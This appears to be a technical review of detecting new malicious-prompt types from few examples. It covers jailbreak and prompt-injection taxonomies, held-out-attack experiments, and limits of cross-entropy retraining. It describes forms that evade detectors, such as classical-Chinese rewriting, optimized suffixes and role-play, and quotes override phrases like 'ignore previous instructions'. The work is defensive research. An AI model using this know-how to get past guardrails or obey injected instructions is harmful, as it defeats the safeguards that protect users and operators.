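# Few-shot learning for detecting new types of malicious prompt

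## A new kind of malicious prompt with only a few known examples

A malicious prompt is a text meant to make a large language model break its rules or disobey its user's instructions. Companies that run these models, which power chatbots and AI agents, often screen incoming text with a second, smaller model called a detector (many papers call it a guardrail or a guard). The detector labels each text malicious or benign, and the system blocks the malicious ones. Developers train detectors on large collections of known attacks, but attackers keep inventing new kinds, and when one appears, defenders may have only one example of it, or a few dozen. Few-shot learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn a new category from so few examples.

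In spring 2026, Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, found that harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese were getting past its detector, which it had trained on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the writer keeps the harmful intent but moves the request into an archaic literary style and replaces revealing words with allusion and metaphor. This defeats keyword matching and shallow analysis of meaning. To teach the detector this style, the company's security staff prepared a description and at least 30 examples.

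On a test set of 1,039 harmful and 898 benign texts, the detector had an F1 score of 72.7 out of 100, only slightly above the 69.8 it would have scored by flagging every text. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are harmful and the share of harmful texts that are flagged.) The score is low partly because Ming and colleagues gathered cases that the deployed detector had got wrong, and it would have done better on ordinary traffic. Still, the detector had learned very little about this style from 200,000 records. The usual remedy is to add the new examples to the training data and retrain with cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, but 30 examples may be too few for that to work well.

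### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and detectors

Malicious prompts come in two overlapping kinds. A jailbreak tries to get a model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. A prompt injection is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and it works because models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are supposed to process. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes this distinction and gives examples of each kind occurring without the other. Someone who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has injected a prompt but has broken only the shop's rules. Getting forbidden content from a model that has no developer instructions is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override. An injection is direct when the attacker types it as the user, and indirect when it is in a web page,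 email or document that the model reads for someone else.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak more narrowly, as an attack by the system's primary user, which excludes malicious instructions planted in a web page. The difference matters when comparing datasets but matters less for detection, where both kinds of attack count as malicious prompts. An attack type is a group of malicious prompts that share one technique, such as role-play framing or encoding the request in a cipher. Types can overlap. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of known injections by technique and found that most combine several.

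Injections pose a further problem that more examples cannot solve, because whether a sentence is an injection can depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is just content, and an agent that obeys it has been hijacked. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence is a legitimate command. A detector given only the document cannot tell these cases apart.

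A detector reaches its decision in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the text *x* into a vector *z* = *f*(*x*), called its embedding.
2. A scoring function turns the embedding into one number, *s*(*z*), which is higher for more suspicious texts.
3. The detector flags the text if *s*(*z*) reaches a threshold *γ*, and otherwise lets it through.

Raising *γ* disrupts fewer harmless users but lets more attacks through. In some detectors, a single language model performs all of these steps. Sangfor's detector generates "harmful" or "benign" as its first word and uses the probability of that word as its confidence in the verdict. Distinguishing the steps is still useful because a developer can use new examples to adjust any of them, by retraining the encoder, changing how the score depends on the embedding, or just moving the threshold.

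The three-step scheme and the phrase "adversarial text" both predate jailbreaks, and the phrase can mislead readers. In the older kind of attack, an attacker swaps words or adds typos so that a text keeps its meaning but a classifier, such as one for sentiment, gives it the wrong label. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for such attacks. A malicious prompt targets a language model's behaviour and need not be an altered copy of a harmless text.

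### The measures

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | One labelled example of the new attack type; *k*-shot means that *k* are available | Five known classical-Chinese attacks make a 5-shot problem |
| Support set | The few labelled examples from which a method learns the new type | Those five attacks, plus five harmless classical-Chinese texts if the method needs them |
| False-positive rate | The share of benign texts that the detector flags | 10 flagged out of 1,000 benign texts: 1% |
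| Miss rate | The share of malicious texts that the detector lets through | 30 let through out of 100 attacks: 30% |
| AUC | The probability that a random malicious text scores above a random benign one | At 0.9, the malicious text scores higher in 90 of 100 random pairs |
| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer from the whole protected system | Of 100 attempts the detector misses 30, and the model refuses 20 of those: 10% |

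The fourth and last rows describe the same hundred attacks, but their numbers differ by a factor of three. An attack success rate measures the detector and the protected model together, so it can be low even with a weak detector if the model refuses the attacks that the detector misses.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a working system has to pick one threshold, usually a strict one. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The researchers searched about 19,700 real chatbot prompts from WildChat, a public collection, and found 54 jailbreaks. There may have been more, because they looked only at prompts that drew a toxic answer from one particular model and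 so would have missed failed attempts. On that traffic, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag roughly 197 harmless prompts to catch at most the 54 known jailbreaks. The researchers therefore report how many attacks a detector catches when its false-positive rate is held at 1% or 0.1%.

### Why there are so few examples

Examples of attacks are plentiful, but examples of a type that nobody has catalogued yet are scarce. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey with the same abbreviated title (short for "systematization of knowledge"), comes with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Yet a large corpus can contain few types. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 15,387 injections on the public internet, and 54 templates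 accounted for 95% of them. Even known types can have few examples. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test for injection detectors, sorts attacks into six subtypes and includes many attacks written for it from templates, mostly for the two subtypes with few labelled examples elsewhere.

New techniques arrive one at a time. Piet and colleagues collected jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on them. After filtering, they had 76 distinct, reusable jailbreaks from about ten months of 2023, or fewer than two a week. They describe a process in which somebody discovers a jailbreak and others then adopt it at scale, so defenders have their best chance to act early on, when they have the fewest examples to learn from.

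Data on new attacks is also hard to get. The natural place to look is the traffic of the big model providers, but Piet and colleagues could not test on it because of privacy restrictions. Most researchers who publish a new attack describe the method, but Ming and colleagues complain that few release a test set with it.

Somebody then has to label what turns up, which takes judgement. Khodayari and colleagues searched a large crawl of the web for phrases typical of injections and got 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real. The same phrases also appear in tutorials, code samples and news stories about prompt injection, and two human reviewers had to separate these from the real injections. Piet and colleagues kept at most 938 of the 2,674 distinct prompts in the JailbreakHub dataset, even though all of them were already labelled "jailbreak". Many of the rejected prompts were single-purpose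 role-play stories, which another team might well have counted, so part of the disagreement is over what a jailbreak is. Labelling a request in classical Chinese also requires someone who can read the language.

Finally, a new technique is rare in traffic at first. Even familiar injections are rare on the open web. A search of 1.2 billion web addresses found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page per 124,000 addresses. That search could only find wordings close to the 3,963 phrases already on its list, so it would have missed most injections built on a new idea. The count is therefore little evidence of how common new types are, and keyword search is a poor way to collect them.

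### Familiar harm in a new form, and new harm in ordinary words

Ming and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a threat can be new. In one, the harm is familiar and the form is not. Classical-Chinese rewriting belongs here, and so do role-play and a technique that dresses a request up as a system of equations. In the other, the form is perfectly ordinary and the harm is one that the detector never learned about. Their examples include requests for gambling advice and confident safety tips that would make a gas leak more dangerous. Nothing about the wording of such a text looks like an attack. (Strictly speaking it may involve no attack technique at all. The detector's training simply never covered the topic.)

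A new form and a new topic can push a detector into opposite mistakes. On Sangfor's role-play test set, the original detector missed only 2.6% of the harmful texts but flagged 66.9% of the benign ones, in effect treating role-play itself as a sign of harm. On gambling, it missed 57.4% of the harmful texts and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. These results come from one test set of each kind, and the pattern may not hold in general. A detector can also miss harmful requests in a new form, as happened with the classical-Chinese requests.

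A support set should include different harmless examples depending on whether the form or the harm of the attack is new. When the form is new, a detector given only attacks may learn to treat the form itself as malicious, and would then also block a literature student writing in the same style. It needs harmless texts in that style for contrast. When the harm is new, it needs harmless texts on the same topic, such as a question about how banks detect illegal gambling money. In both cases, the detector learns about as much from the benign examples as from the malicious ones, so a set of 30 attacks is not enough on its own.

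A prompt with a new form is also easier to notice than one with a new subject. Text in an odd style stands out from normal traffic even if nobody has labelled anything like it, while a plainly worded question about betting strategy does not. A method that starts by looking for unusual text may therefore miss the betting question.

### Three tasks

Papers on new attacks tend to promise "generalisation" or "adaptation", and under those words one finds at least three different tasks.

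One task is to catch an attack type without any examples of it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), for example, disguised each of 100 plain unsafe requests in three ways and ran the results through Llama Guard, a widely used detector that had not been trained on those disguises. A variant of this task looks at the stream of prompts instead of single prompts. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) signals when the mix of incoming attacks has shifted enough that somebody should recalibrate or add a new category, while an ordinary detector still screens each prompt.

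Learning a new type of attack from *k* examples is the few-shot task proper. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this task, built around six attack strategies. A defence is given a small number of successful attacks from each strategy, adapts to them, and is then tested on new attacks that use the same strategies to ask for different harmful things. The benchmark measures the attack success rate and how often the adapted system refuses harmless queries. A second test uses altered versions of each strategy. For example, a defence adapted to requests in Caesar cipher or ASCII codes is tested on requests in Morse code. Morse code could be classed as a new attack type or as the old one with a different alphabet. No fact settles which is right, but the choice determines whether a good score on Morse counts as learning a type from examples or as catching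 an unseen one.

The remaining task is to retrain the detector repeatedly as new types of malicious prompt accumulate. Piet and colleagues train a detector on the first month of a ten-month record and then update it every week. Ming and colleagues retrain theirs in six rounds, one for each new threat. After each update, the detector must still recognize the earlier types. An update that teaches it to catch attacks in classical Chinese but makes it miss role-play attacks is no improvement, and a test on the newest type alone would not reveal the loss.

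Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. A detector may catch prompts in Base64, a common text encoding, without having trained on any, because its training data included a similar-looking encoding. The same detector may barely improve when given 30 examples in classical Chinese. Success at any of these tasks also doesn't show that one training method is better than another. Many few-shot methods replace or supplement cross-entropy with metric learning, which trains the encoder so that the distance between embeddings reflects whether two texts belong together. To show that metric learning helps, an experiment has to train with and without it, using the same support set and starting encoder, and compare miss rates at the same false-positive rate.

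## How well detectors catch attack types they were not trained on

The better a detector catches a new attack type without having trained on it, the less a defender needs examples of that type. Researchers can estimate this by leaving some known attacks out of the training data and counting how many of them the detector catches. Published results range from catching every held-out attack to missing more than half, mostly because researchers held out different attacks.

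### Three experiments with very different results

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) leaves whole datasets out of training. Its collection has 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. They cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to get a password out of a chatbot, and harmless questions and emails. The detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations (the numbers inside the network) at the end of the user's message. Training changes only the weights of that sum, not the language model.

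Fomin first tested the probe the usual way, mixing all the datasets, training on four fifths of the texts and testing on the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, as the encoder, the AUC was 0.996. Fomin then trained on every dataset but one, tested on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. This took 17 rounds, because Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one. The AUC fell to 0.912, meaning that a random benign text outscored a random malicious one 88 times in 1,000 instead of 4. The AUC fell by 0.080 with Google's Gemma-3-27B, and by 0.154 and 0.165 with two small Qwen models from Alibaba.

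Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, where they withheld all examples of one jailbreak type at a time from training and then tested on those examples. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. BERT caught all of the prompts that invoke a "sudo mode" or tell the chatbot to act as a superior model, and 96% of both the role-play prompts and those that ask for a simulated jailbreak. The worst result was 92%, for "ethical appeal", in which the user makes a moral case for breaking the rules. With all types in the training data, BERT caught 98.3% of jailbreaks, so withholding a type made little difference.

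Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, went further and trained on only one type of injection at a time. Their detector measures where a language model directs its attention while reading. Such models contain hundreds of attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token counts. For each head, the researchers compute

*ρ* = *S*<sub>ins</sub> / (*S*<sub>ins</sub> + *S*<sub>data</sub>),

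where *S*<sub>ins</sub> is the attention going to the developer's instructions and *S*<sub>data</sub> the attention going to the text that the model is supposed to process. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) An instruction planted in the data pulls some heads towards the data, which lowers their *ρ*. A logistic regression on these ratios needs only about ten heads to detect an injection. Qin and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of six injection types and tested each one on all six. The AUC was 1.000 for every pairing, in four settings that covered sentiment classification, translation, summarization and reading comprehension.

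### Dataset shortcuts

Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign texts. Every text from the Enron email collection is benign, so a probe that recognizes the layout of an Enron email can label all of them correctly without learning anything about attacks. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to what makes a text malicious, and it may fail on data from other sources. When the training data included Enron emails, Fomin's probe labelled 99.2% of other Enron emails correctly. Without them, it labelled 82.6% correctly, wrongly flagging about one in six.

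To find out how easily a probe could take such shortcuts, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It worked on the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text and each ideally representing one concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the simplest baseline. With raw activations as input instead, it was right 89.1% of the time.

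This proves that the information is there, but a detector might ignore it. Fomin therefore also checked how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. If *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of feature *j* in the full detector, and *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> its weight after retraining without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*r<sub>j</sub>* = min<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w<sub>j</sub>*.

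A retention near 1 means the feature's weight hardly changes whichever dataset is left out. A value near zero means the weight came almost entirely from one dataset, and a negative value means the weight changes sign without that dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features counted as shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, rising on Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

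Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop from 0.996 to 0.912. Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Single-class datasets do not fully explain the drop either, since the gap between the two ways of testing was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and benign texts. Some of the drop presumably occurs because a new dataset contains attacks unlike the old ones, which would lower the score of even a detector free of shortcuts.

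Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none of them moved the overall result by more than two points:

- Training a representation from which a second classifier cannot tell the dataset gained 0.4 points, with results that varied a lot between runs.
- Two ways of giving small datasets more weight lost 1.0 and 0.5 points.
- Balancing the categories of attack lost 0.8 points.
- Balancing malicious and benign texts made practically no difference.
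- Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma gained 0.7 points.
- Deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset lost 1.75 points.

The last of these, deleting the directions that identify a dataset, is the most informative. It raised detection of one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered detection of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the dataset directions must also carry information about attacks. This overlap makes sense when a dataset contains a single technique. Identifying the dataset is then nearly the same as identifying the technique, so removing information about one removes much of the information about the other. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so more tuning might improve them.

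Shortcuts also cause false alarms. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that defences against prompt injection rely on a text's position in the prompt, its trigger words and its topic, and so refuse harmless inputs that share those features.

### What the held-out attacks share with the training data

In the BASIS experiment, the six attack types share much of their wording. They use different tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, pretending that the task is already complete, or claiming to come from an administrator, and a "combined" type uses several of these together. But nearly all the templates then demand that the model's entire response be exactly a given phrase, and every template ends with the same fixed sentences, which begin "Output nothing else." A text search for those three words would also have transferred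 perfectly between any two types. The benign texts were ordinary film reviews, news articles and the like, so the detector only had to detect a command in the data.

However, the detector uses attention ratios rather than the words themselves. Qin and colleagues also tested it on injections without fixed templates, which they produced with two optimization methods and tuned to evade it. Each method produced 50 injections. Of the 100, 99 took control of the model, and the system blocked all 99. The test covered only one task and one model, but it suggests that the attention ratios reflect more than the shared wording.

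Detectors that ranked the test texts perfectly still differed in confidence. Average cross-entropy on those texts was between 0.15 and 0.27 for detectors trained on a single attack type, and between 0.03 and 0.04 for one trained on all six. Qin and colleagues take this as a reason to train on a mixture. However, the mixed detector's advantage may come from having more training data rather than more variety, since their split leaves only about 250 training attacks of each type.

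Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, got a similarly high score for detecting attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. They left out one family of attacks at a time, and their detector caught 99.98% of the missing family with no false alarms. It links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one and classifies the resulting graph by its shape and the strength of its links. The held-out attacks share a pattern of behaviour, since an attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request produces much the same graph whatever the technique. The result is encouraging for catching persistent attackers, but it has little bearing on a new type of attack that needs only one prompt.

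The attack types that Hawkins and colleagues held out share a source. Of their 1,483 jailbreaks, 1,405 come from one collection, which also supplied 13,735 ordinary prompts. The jailbreaks also share vocabulary, and their most frequent keywords include "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "DAN", the name of a famous jailbreak persona. A detector trained without any "sudo mode" prompts is still trained on many prompts that discuss OpenAI's policies and how to get round them. Three of the five tested types belong to one larger family, which the researchers call privilege escalation, so withholding one of them left two closely related types in the training data.

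The type labels are also unreliable. People labelled only a small part of the collection, including 10 ethical appeals. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and used them to label the rest, with an accuracy of more than 80% for each type. An accuracy of 80% is easy to reach for a rare type, because a classifier that never applied the label "ethical appeal" would have been right on over 90% of the hand-labelled prompts. A wrong label can leave an example of the supposedly withheld type in the training data.

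Data augmentation may have caused another leak. Hawkins and colleagues made altered copies of their prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and then swapping in synonyms. If they did this before splitting the data, a test prompt could have a near-copy in the training set. The paper describes the augmentation before the split but doesn't state which was done first. All fifteen counts in the table of hand-labelled types are even, which would be a strange coincidence unless each prompt was counted along with one altered copy. In that case the augmentation came first, and the 10 ethical appeals are 5 originals and 5 copies. The leak would then affect the ordinary test most, because it splits the data at random. When a whole type is withheld from training, a copy is normally withheld with its original, but it stays in the training set if the classifier gave the two different labels.

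For these reasons, 92% to 100% is probably too optimistic for a new jailbreak. The order of the results is still plausible. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the low score on ethical appeals to their being the most distinct type, but they do not report how many prompts each test contained, and a difference between 92% and 96% could be chance. Distance from known attacks helps, however, when a detector is designed to raise an alarm for novelty. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* proves that its stream monitor works best on attacks far from every known source.

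| Experiment | Left out of training | Still shared with the training data | Result on the missing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | One dataset of 17 | Often the broad category of attack | AUC 0.912, against 0.996 in the usual test |
| Hawkins and colleagues | One jailbreak type | Source, vocabulary, sometimes close relatives | 92–100% caught |
| Qin and colleagues | Five injection types of six | Wording of the demand, kind of benign text | AUC 1.000 |
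| Nayan and colleagues | One family of extraction attacks | Pattern of repeated, similar queries | 99.98% caught |

### Separating the source from the technique

Leaving a dataset out of training removes one source of attacks, but the detector may still see the same techniques in other datasets. Fomin's results for individual datasets suggest that this often helps the detector little.

| Category | Missing dataset | Texts labelled correctly |
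|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | AdvBench | 90.8% |
| | HarmBench | 42.8% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | 78.6% |
| | Yanismiraoui | 55.8% |
| Indirect injections | InjecAgent | 98.9% |
| | LLMail | 71.4% |
| | BIPIA | 63.1% |

These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B. At least nine tenths of the prompts in each dataset are malicious, so the percentages are close to the share of attacks caught. They depend on a fixed threshold, and a low figure can mean that the probe scored all the attacks too low even though it ranked them sensibly. The figures still vary widely. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught nine tenths of one and fewer than half of the other. Fomin found more variation within categories than between them.

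In a second, more direct test, Fomin left out a whole category at once, such as all jailbreak datasets, instead of a single dataset. If the detector had been learning the technique from the other datasets in the category, its accuracy should have dropped further. Accuracy did drop for plain harmful requests, from 71.1% to 44.6%, but it barely changed for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%) and indirect injections (62.3% to 61.6%). On LLMail, a set of injections in emails, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also left out.

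This may be because the probe learned only about particular jailbreak datasets, not about jailbreaking in general. Or the categories may be too broad, and a role-play prompt in English and an override in another language should count as separate types, where training on one does little to help detect the other. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a defender who already has thousands of "jailbreaks" or "injections" can't assume that they cover a new dataset with the same label.

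Detection rates also depend on the encoder. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent on Llama-3.1-8B, but an equivalent probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of it. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the probe caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer supplied the activations.

Text classifiers share this weakness with probes. On the same collection, Fomin ran two released classifiers, from the companies ProtectAI and Deepset, that were fine-tuned to detect injections. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 4.2% of benign texts but caught only 8% of the indirect injections. Deepset's caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of the benign texts.

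All of these experiments probably overestimate how well detectors catch new attacks, because researchers can keep an attack out of the detector's training data but not out of the encoder's. AdvBench appeared in 2023 and Meta's Llama-3.1 in 2024, so Llama's training data may have included the "unseen" requests, or discussions of them, before Fomin trained a probe on the model. An encoder cannot have been trained on an attack invented after its release. Real attackers also adapt to the detectors they face, which Fomin's test does not measure. Piet and colleagues found that a detector got worse as new jailbreaks appeared.

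### The same request in a new form

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studies MTK, a detector that has seen no jailbreaks. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 plain harmful requests and 800 benign prompts. The paper tests it on twelve families of jailbreak. On Llama-3-8B its average AUC was 0.962, which might suggest that a detector does not need jailbreaks in its training data.

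Results for single families vary much more. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, MTK caught 95.6% of the prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves jailbreak templates by trial and selection. It caught only 0.2% of the prompts from SAA, which adds a machine-optimized string of characters to a request, even though its AUC for SAA was 0.918. The AUC was high because the SAA prompts generally scored higher than most harmless prompts, but almost all of them still fell below the threshold.

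To separate the attack's form from its content, Tehabsim and colleagues then combined 850 different harmful requests with the SAA template and its suffix. MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts, but 96.9% when they removed the suffix. Like Sangfor's failure on classical Chinese, this was broadly a failure to recognize harmful content in a different form. The result again depends on the encoder. With Mistral-7B, MTK caught 99.9% of the same prompts with the suffix attached.

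Other work from 2026 also finds that a detector's success against one family of attacks is a poor guide to its success against another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares two automated attackers, one that uses genetic search to generate variants of a prompt and one that uses a language model to write them. A guard model let through 3% of the genetic search's attempts and 19% of the language model's, even though the language model tried a median of only 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. The genetic search was the stronger attacker against every other safeguard in the study, but anyone who tested only with it would have overrated the guard model.

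Sometimes even a threshold tuned on known attacks works poorly on new ones. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests detectors that look for unusual shifts in how predictable a text is, or for unpredictable text. These detectors use known attacks only to set the threshold. When one attack family was left out of that tuning, the average F1 score on it was between 0.45 and 0.51 out of 1.

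Examples of the missing type can close such a gap. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. On Llama-3-8B, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%. In a control that used 200 more ordinary harmful requests instead, detection stayed at 0.2%, so the improvement came from the form of the new prompts, not from new material alone. However, average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral-7B, adding the SAA-style prompts lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Two hundred examples is also several times what a defender is likely to have when a new attack type first appears.

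## Why cross-entropy training makes poor use of a few examples

Adding a few new attacks to a detector's training data and retraining with cross-entropy can fail for several reasons. The new examples may be too rare to affect training, or the detector may memorize them without learning what they have in common. Retraining may also damage the encoder, give a different result on every run, or make the detector forget older attacks. Only some of these problems come from cross-entropy itself. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and other text tasks, so applying it to malicious prompts is partly conjecture.

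### The loss and its gradient

In the simplest detector, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, *s* = *w*·*z* + *b*. The logistic function turns it into a probability that the text is malicious:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>).

Let *y* be 1 for a malicious text and 0 for a benign one. The cross-entropy loss on that text is

*L* = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the detector gives to the correct label. The loss takes the same form for detectors with more than two labels and for those that generate their verdict as a word.

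Gradient descent lowers the average loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a malicious text, *L* = −log *p*, whose derivative with respect to *p* is −1/*p*. The derivative of *p* with respect to *s* is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two gives *p* − 1. For a benign text, the same calculation gives *p*, so in both cases

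∂*L*/∂*s* = *p* − *y*, and ∂*L*/∂*w* = (*p* − *y*) *z*.

Under cross-entropy, each example's gradient is the detector's error times the example's embedding. If the detector gives a new attack a 0.02 probability of being malicious, the error is 0.98. For a familiar attack with a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01. The new attack therefore has about 98 times the influence of the familiar one, if their embeddings are about equally long. This should help the detector learn new attacks, but examples of them are also very rare.

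### Eight examples among 200,000

Suppose a developer adds eight examples of a new attack to 200,000 old records, about as many as Sangfor used. Training updates the weights once per batch, using the batch's average gradient. With 32 texts per batch, one pass through the data takes about 6,250 updates. At most eight of those updates, or about one in 780, use a new example. With 30 new examples, at most about one in 210 would.

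A new example has a strong effect when it appears in a batch. Its multiplier is 0.98, while those of the other 31 texts add up to only 0.31 if the detector's average error on them is 0.01. But hundreds of updates without any new example follow, and they may undo the change. Over a full pass, the multipliers of the eight new examples add up to 7.8, and those of the old records to 2,000. The real imbalance is smaller, because the old records' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel.

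By this arithmetic, the new examples have little influence on each pass, but the detector may still learn them. A large network can usually fit both the old and the new data, and the new examples keep their large gradients until it does, so dilution mainly delays learning. It probably matters most when training stops after a few passes, or when the old data contain many similar-looking texts with the opposite label, such as harmless classical poems.

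### Giving the new examples more weight

An obvious remedy is to multiply the loss on each new example by a weight, or to repeat the example, which has much the same effect. A weight of 25,000 would give the eight new examples as much total influence as the 200,000 old records.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of importance weights fades during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, they no longer had a clear relationship to that number. Byrd and Lipton got a similar result when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights inside the network,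 restored some of the effect. A smaller project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weighting mattered mainly early in training.

The form of the loss helps explain this. When a detector classifies a text correctly by a wide margin *s*, the loss is close to e<sup>−*s*</sup>. Multiplying the loss by a weight *c* gives e<sup>−(*s* − ln *c*)</sup>, which has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln *c*. This reduction is 5.5 for a weight of 256 and only 10.1 for a weight of 25,000. If the network can fit all the data, training keeps increasing the margins, so a fixed reduction matters less and less. But the reduction may take a long time to become negligible, and Byrd and Lipton's largest weight was about a hundredth of what eight examples would need.

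Even when a detector fits the upweighted examples perfectly, it may not recognize others like them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, where blond men were rare, so the networks could use gender as a shortcut. The researchers grouped the images by hair colour and gender, and weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. Larger networks classified every training image correctly but misclassified more than 60% of the test images in their worst group, apparently because they had relied on gender and memorized the exceptions.

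Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires the least memorization. If a shortcut works for nearly all the data, a model memorizes less by keeping the shortcut and storing the few exceptions than by learning a better rule. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the exceptions when these were as common as the examples that fit the shortcut, or when the researchers removed the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorized exceptions to a small share of a network's neurons. Interfering with these neurons greatly reduced accuracy on the rare groups but had little effect on the common ones.

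A prompt detector could fail in the same way. If blunt wording separates nearly all the old attacks from harmless text, the detector can keep relying on that wording and memorize eight new attacks in classical Chinese. It would then have perfect training accuracy but still miss a ninth attack of that kind. This is a conjecture, but a developer can test it by holding a few of the new examples out of training.

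Sagawa and colleagues had more success discarding data from the common groups. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. With only eight new examples, though, a balanced training set would leave out almost all the older attacks.

### Many boundaries fit eight points

Suppose the developer freezes an encoder with 768-dimensional embeddings, the size standard BERT produces, and trains only the weights *w* on eight labelled texts. Requiring a particular score on each text gives eight equations in 768 unknowns. Unless the embeddings are linearly dependent, the solutions form a 760-dimensional family. This is true for any of the 256 ways to label the texts, so the detector could fit random labels equally well. Perfect accuracy on these eight texts is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything useful. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized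 Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) states more generally that a linear boundary can almost always separate the training data when there are far more dimensions than examples.

The training algorithm determines which of these boundaries the detector ends up with. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where gradient descent leads when a linear model can separate the data. The loss then has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always lowers it further. As the weights grow, they follow

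*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + *ρ*(*t*),

where *t* is the number of updates and *ρ*(*t*) grows much more slowly than log *t*. The vector *ŵ* points in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

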